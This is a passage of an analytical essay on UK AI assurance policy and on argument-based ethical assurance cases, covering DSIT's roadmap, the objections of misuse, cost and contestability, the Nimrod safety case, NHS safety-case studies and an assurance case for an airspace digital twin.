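DSIT set out the current policy in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025). DSIT estimates that 524 companies worked in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024 and added about £1 billion to the economy. But specialist third-party firms made up a fairly small part of the market, and customers had no good way to judge the quality of what they were buying. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

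DSIT considered three ways to improve quality. It could support a profession whose members earn a certificate or join a register, certify the processes that assurance firms use, or accredit the firms themselves. It chose to start with the profession and judged the market too immature for the other two options. Certifying the products was outside the scope of the exercise.

Some of DSIT's concerns about certifying assurance processes now fit Burr's argument well. It worries that certification could imply a consensus that doesn't exist, and that certificates are too static for a field whose best practice keeps changing. An assurance case, by contrast, can be revised continually. But DSIT's response is to raise the standard of the people who make the judgements, and its roadmap does not mention assurance cases.

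By June 2026 the government had launched the consortium that is supposed to build this profession. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the consortium will write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and map the information that assurance providers need from their clients. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it for an initial year. The founding members include the national standards and accreditation bodies and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. The Turing and York are not founding members. All three projects were still under way when techUK's *One year on* reviewed progress after the roadmap's first anniversary.

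In its 2025 roadmap, the government promised an £11 million fund for new assurance techniques. In January 2026, it put £10.5 million into a centre for AI measurement at the National Physical Laboratory and described the centre as a central pillar of that fund (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). Better measurement would give assurance cases better evidence, but it would not settle disputes like the one over COMPAS.

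Assurance cases therefore have no formal place in UK assurance policy, though the policy doesn't rule them out. The most promising place for them is the consortium's work on the information auditors need. Auditors often struggle to get this information, which DSIT says might include a system's requirements, its training data and records of how the organisation oversees it. A developer with a good assurance case would already have much of this material, sorted by the claim it supports. The skills framework is another possibility. Research that DSIT carried out with the Turing found that auditors need to evaluate a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance, which requires them to explain why the evidence justifies their verdict.

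One part of government, the AI Security Institute (AISI), does work with structured arguments, though only about safety. AISI studies the risks of the most advanced AI systems, and *Our Research Agenda* explains that its teams research these arguments, called safety cases, and use them to decide which experiments to prioritise. In 2024 AISI called safety cases an important part of a developer's approach to safety but not the only one. It said nobody could yet write a full case covering dangers such as loss of control for models much more advanced than those of the time, so it planned to write sketches, which lay out how an argument might go and reveal what evidence is missing. AISI was also unsure how much formal structure the arguments should have, and expected the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a growing body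 of work by other researchers that applies the method to the most advanced AI. AISI's work on safety cases is research, and it places no duty on developers to produce them.

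## Objections about misuse, cost, contestability and effectiveness

Burr and Leslie anticipated most of the obvious objections to ethical assurance in their 2021 preprint. Their answers on misuse, cost and contestability vary in quality. The evidence on whether assurance cases lead to better systems is still inconclusive, as they concede in the preprint.

### Misuse

A company could use a polished assurance case to make a bad project look respectable. Burr and Leslie reply that people can misuse almost any tool of this kind, but they find this answer unsatisfying. Their better answer is that a written argument gives critics something specific to challenge. If a developer claims fairness on thin evidence, readers can see the weakness, press for a better argument or use any available legal means to hold the developer to account. They also think the method prevents superficial "ethics washing"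 because a team has to document the links between its actions and its justifications throughout the project.

Documentation doesn't prevent much by itself, as the loss of the RAF's Nimrod showed. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) recounts that the defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up its safety case, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance*. They finished in March 2005, about eighteen months before the fire.

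Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, found that the safety case "missed the key dangers". The people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was "safe anyway", so the work became a "tick-box" exercise. But in a passage that appears in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he says that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He also found faults such as "bureaucratic length" in a significant proportion of the ministry's other safety cases. That December, Haddon-Cave noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

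Burr and Leslie themselves discuss the Nimrod and put much of the blame on organisational culture. They say an assurance case is only one part of a broader commitment to reflection and participation. Their reading of the review is fair, but it undermines their answer on misuse, because a company that wants ethical cover is unlikely to have that commitment. A reader can't tell from a diagram whether the team meant what it wrote.

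Openness is a better safeguard. The Nimrod was a military aircraft, so the public had little chance to question its safety case, and an outsider who didn't assume it was safe might have asked about fire. But some evidence has to stay secret, and most outsiders can't check it. Burr and Leslie would have independent auditors do so, but the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, who didn't catch its flaws. A regulator would want to know what the auditor actually examined and who could overrule the auditor.

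The problem already arises in the assurance case by Keane and colleagues, including Burr, for a digital twin of UK airspace. The twin uses operational flight data from NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, which controls access for security reasons. Some of the checks depend on NATS's proprietary code. An outsider can criticise the published argument but would struggle to rerun the tests. Open argument therefore protects against misuse when critics have access to the evidence and a reason to look at it, but otherwise a dishonest case could stand for a long time.

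### Cost

Small firms and public bodies may lack the staff, money or skills to write assurance cases on top of their legal duties. Burr and Leslie accept this concern as valid. Their main reply is that ethical assurance organises work a team already has to do, such as a data protection impact assessment. They add that the effort should be proportionate to the risk. A team with a very low-risk project might use the method only to guide and record its thinking, without writing a full case. Argument patterns could help a team assess risks early, and certificates could serve as ready-made evidence.

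These answers address the paperwork well, but participation is likely to cost more. No template or existing document can replace the representative group that chose the fairness constraint in the triage example, and a small clinic would have to recruit its members, brief them and perhaps pay them. Proportionality is also hard to apply, because a team has to judge how risky its project is before doing the analysis that might reveal the risk. In the diabetes tool, for example, replacing missing values with averages could easily have looked low-risk at first.

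The method's promoters acknowledge its burden in the UK government's catalogue of assurance techniques. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* warns that an assurance case needs wide involvement and expertise across a team, which may take significant time and organisational capacity and can be a barrier in large or distributed teams. The Alan Turing Institute and University of York give the same warning in their entry on the TEA platform, but say that teams can follow "tiered or proportional approaches". Neither entry estimates the hours or money involved.

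A survey that the Turing ran in the summer of 2024 gives some idea of what holds people back. It asked people who work on digital twins what support they would need to adopt the TEA tool. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Analysis of Survey Results*, most wanted a demonstration of its value, to justify the effort of building an assurance case. Skills training was the next most common request. A substantial number chose cost or lack of time as likely obstacles, but fewer than chose either of those. The Institute reports this ranking without percentages. It does give figures for interest in a tool for argument-based assurance:

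| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| It would increase trust in their digital twins | 48% |
| Interested, but needed more information | 38% |
| Saw no value in it | 14% |

Seventy-two per cent of respondents said their organisation had no established definition or framework for a trustworthy and ethical digital twin. These organisations would have to decide what to assure before starting on an argument.

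The Alan Turing Institute's *Survey Methodology and Information* reports only 50 responses, 33 of them from the UK, from people recruited through newsletters and social media. People who volunteer for a survey about assurance are probably keener on it than their colleagues. Even so, the ranking suggests that many respondents doubt the result of assurance is worth having, so a cheaper method wouldn't be enough to persuade them.

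Hospitals provide better evidence about the labour involved. In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) studied a programme in which clinical teams at nine NHS sites wrote safety cases for parts of patient care, such as prescribing in an acute medical unit. The teams found the work difficult and labour-intensive, even with training and support, and one site failed to produce a required safety case. The finished documents had a median length of 43 pages, and the longest was 360 pages. These teams had to argue only about safety, whereas a team writing an ethical case must also decide which values matter and what they mean.

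### Contestability

An assurance case is always defeasible, and people may dispute its ethical goal as well as its evidence. Burr and Leslie call this "a feature (and not a bug)" because the social effects of many technologies only become apparent in use, and a method that ignored this uncertainty would lead to overconfident claims. They also think that an argument open to revision encourages developers to consult widely, build the case in stages and leave room for other ideas about what the technology should achieve.

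But a regulator has to approve a system or refuse it, and safety regulators already do this with evidence that might turn out to be wrong. As Liberati and colleagues explain, the regulator reviews the safety case, then either grants a licence to operate or asks for more analysis, better justification or further measures to reduce risk. The operator usually has to show that it has made risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which gives the regulator a stopping point. A regulator could similarly approve the triage tool for two years, and reopen the decision if the tool began to miss many more deteriorating patients in one age group than in another.

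Disputes about the goal are more difficult. Burr and Leslie admit that it isn't clear whether this approach to risk will transfer to ethics. It works for safety because people mostly agree on what counts as harm. They want each ethical goal to rest on a value that people share, such as human dignity. But both sides of the dispute over COMPAS could have endorsed fairness and still disagreed about what it meant. An assurance case can inform the choice between meanings, but at some point a legislature, a regulator or a court has to make it, and Burr and Leslie don't explain who should do so or when.

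One way to narrow such disputes is to fix the principles in advance. Zoe Porter and three colleagues at York do this in the PRAISE pattern, which they set out in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. They take four principles from medical ethics and require an argument for each:

- **Justice:** the benefits and risks are fairly distributed among the people affected.
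- **Beneficence:** the system benefits them.
- **Non-maleficence:** it does them no unjustified harm.
- **Respect for human autonomy:** they can still live and act according to their own reasons.

Transparency, of both the system and the assurance process, supports all four. The goal claim is that using the system in its intended context is ethically acceptable, by which Porter and colleagues mean that nobody affected could reasonably object. They illustrate the pattern with a robo-taxi service in a city centre. Under PRAISE, the operator would have to show that its cars rarely crash and also consider who benefits and who bears the remaining risk, for instance if passengers gained most of the benefit while pedestrians faced most of the danger.

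Burr and Leslie prefer patterns that develop from practice or discussion with the people affected. Porter and colleagues' approach differs only partly from this. They call it a "hybrid" because affected people are meant to help apply the pattern to each system and may prompt its authors to revise it.

PRAISE has a practical advantage for a regulator because it is available now. Patterns can only emerge from practice once there are enough finished ethical assurance cases to compare, and there are very few. PRAISE's fixed list also makes it harder for a developer to leave out an awkward principle. People will still disagree over which objections to a robo-taxi are reasonable, but starting with the four principles and letting affected people revise them seems better than waiting for a pattern to appear. According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument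 to assure AI*, York has since built on PRAISE in its BIG Argument, a broader approach to AI safety cases that also covers the most advanced models.

Contestability is also a strength only if somebody contests the argument. Engineers call a reason to doubt an assurance case a "defeater". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a search for examples in papers published from 2004 to 2024, which frequently turned up partial assurance cases that didn't mention defeaters. Some authors may have left them out to save space. But if safety engineers often publish arguments without recording the doubts about them, AI developers probably will too, unless someone requires otherwise.

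### Do assurance cases improve outcomes?

Burr and Leslie draw on *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) for two explanations of the lack of evidence. First, industries mostly use safety cases to prevent rare catastrophes, such as the loss of an aircraft, so there are too few events for useful statistics. Second, practice varies so much between industries that it is hard to tell which features of a safety case, or of the culture around it, make a difference. Sujan and Habli add that advocates often don't spell out what benefits they expect or how safety cases would produce them. Regulators and companies mostly adopt safety cases because they seem like a good idea.

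After many reported incidents with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance in 2010 recommending that manufacturers submit a safety case. By 2021, according to Sujan and Habli, nobody had evaluated whether this had reduced the number of incidents.

Burr and Leslie expect ethical assurance to face similar problems. The shortage of events should be less serious, though, because a triage tool makes predictions every day, and a hospital could compare the tool's errors across groups of patients within months. Researchers could also ask some project teams to write a fairness case and others to work as usual, then measure the difference. They would first have to agree on a measure of fairness, which is harder than agreeing on how to count plane crashes.

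The study of NHS sites by Liberati and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct test, although it concerned patient care rather than AI and didn't measure whether safety cases reduced harm. The researchers conducted 143 interviews and analysed 13 safety cases. Making a safety case was a good way to find problems. The median number of hazards was 22 among the safety cases that gave a figure, and one team found 99 ways its part of patient care could fail. One team told its hospital's board that its processes were unsafe.

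The teams did much worse at the argument itself. None of the 13 safety cases made an unambiguous, strongly supported claim of safety, and some teams listed what they had done instead of saying how safe the result was. Some claimed improvements that statistical analysis didn't support. The people writing the safety cases couldn't control many of the hazards, such as short staffing, and sometimes the hospital's leaders couldn't either. One senior leader worried that a safety case would divert money to the problem it described and away from worse ones.

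This gives some support to Burr and Leslie's claim that the method helps teams reflect, but casts some doubt on their claim that it helps them justify a conclusion. The conditions were unfavourable, since no regulator was waiting for the documents. Sujan and Habli cite an Australian report that lists a legal duty to make the case and a competent, independent regulator among the conditions for success. UK AI developers have no such duty for ethical claims.

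AI companies could supply some of the missing evidence, but few seem ready to. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that several leading developers now refer to safety cases in their risk management plans, though adoption is limited and experts dispute whether the method suits general-purpose AI. Even leading firms often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents, so they can't learn which of their arguments were wrong. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether assurance cases improve outcomes.

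### The airspace case

The assurance case that Keane and colleagues published in January 2026 shows what the method looks like on a large project. Their digital twin reproduces the upper airspace that controllers manage from the London Area Control Centre. Researchers use it to train and test AI agents that direct air traffic. The goal claim is that the twin has sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses, and the argument has four strands:

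1. The data that enters the twin matches the real world.
2. The virtual airspace represents that data properly and can replay past flights accurately.
3. The twin's predictions of where aircraft will go match the replayed flights.
4. The AI agents receive accurate information, and people can assess what the agents do and why.

Each strand depends on the one before it, which helps the team locate errors. If the replay has passed its own checks, it can't have caused a wrong prediction in the third strand.

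Part of the second strand concerns using a language model to write artificial practice scenarios to specification. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-5 by varying the number of aircraft from 2 to 30, the length of the scenario, and the number of routes and crossings, then averaged the results over 10 invented sectors of airspace. It set the pass mark at 100% because it considered a model that gets simple instructions wrong to be useless. GPT-5 came close without help and reached 100% when given feedback on its errors and allowed to try again.

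This is good evidence for a narrow claim. The tests used a simplified grid, and Keane and colleagues treat the scenarios' resemblance to real traffic as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. More complicated requests would need air traffic controllers to judge the results. Each language model also needs its own claim, so replacing GPT-5 with a newer model would mean repeating the tests.

The third strand has no such clear pass mark. The twin generates many possible paths for a descending aircraft, to reflect things a controller doesn't know, such as its weight. The team used two measures to compare the spread of these paths with real flights by Boeing 737-800s that it had kept out of the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest value of |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|, where *F*(*x*) is the share of real flights with a value of at most *x* and *G*(*x*) is the same share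 for simulated flights. It runs from 0, for a perfect match, to 1. The Wasserstein distance is the total area between the two curves, in the same units as the quantity being compared.

| Quantity | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed, upper part of descent | 0.159 | 2.73 knots |
| Airspeed, lower part of descent | 0.149 | 4.49 knots |
| Rate of descent, upper part | 0.145 | 180 feet per minute |
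| Rate of descent, lower part | 0.149 | 187 feet per minute |
| Time to bottom of descent | 0.158 | 31.8 seconds |

In the last row, if the team ranked the real and simulated descents from quickest to slowest and compared them in pairs, the times would differ by about 32 seconds on average. At some time after the start of descent, the shares of real and simulated flights that had finished descending would differ by almost 16 percentage points.

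It is unclear whether this is good enough. Keane and colleagues require the twin's single best predictions to at least beat the model that the aviation industry normally uses. That model gives only one path per aircraft, so it can't serve as a benchmark for a spread of paths. The team therefore assumes there is no fixed threshold for failure. For now they judge by whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of their model improve on old ones. They state this assumption and give their reasons, as the method requires. But the goal claim depends on the word "sufficient", and a reader can't tell what would count as insufficient here. A regulator would have to settle that before relying on the twin.

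The published argument makes it easier to ask useful questions. For example, the predictor was trained on flights between July and September 2019, so a reader might ask how well it performs in winter weather or on more recent traffic.

Keane and colleagues say that they "do not yet claim" to have assured the twin for its intended use. They describe the case as a map of the evidence they still need and the thresholds that evidence must meet. They also leave out safety, security, ethics and most questions of explainability, so the case can't show whether the method works for the ethical claims Burr and Leslie had in mind. They planned a workshop for March 2026 to gather the views of regulators, government bodies and experts in testing digital twins, but no results appear to be public.
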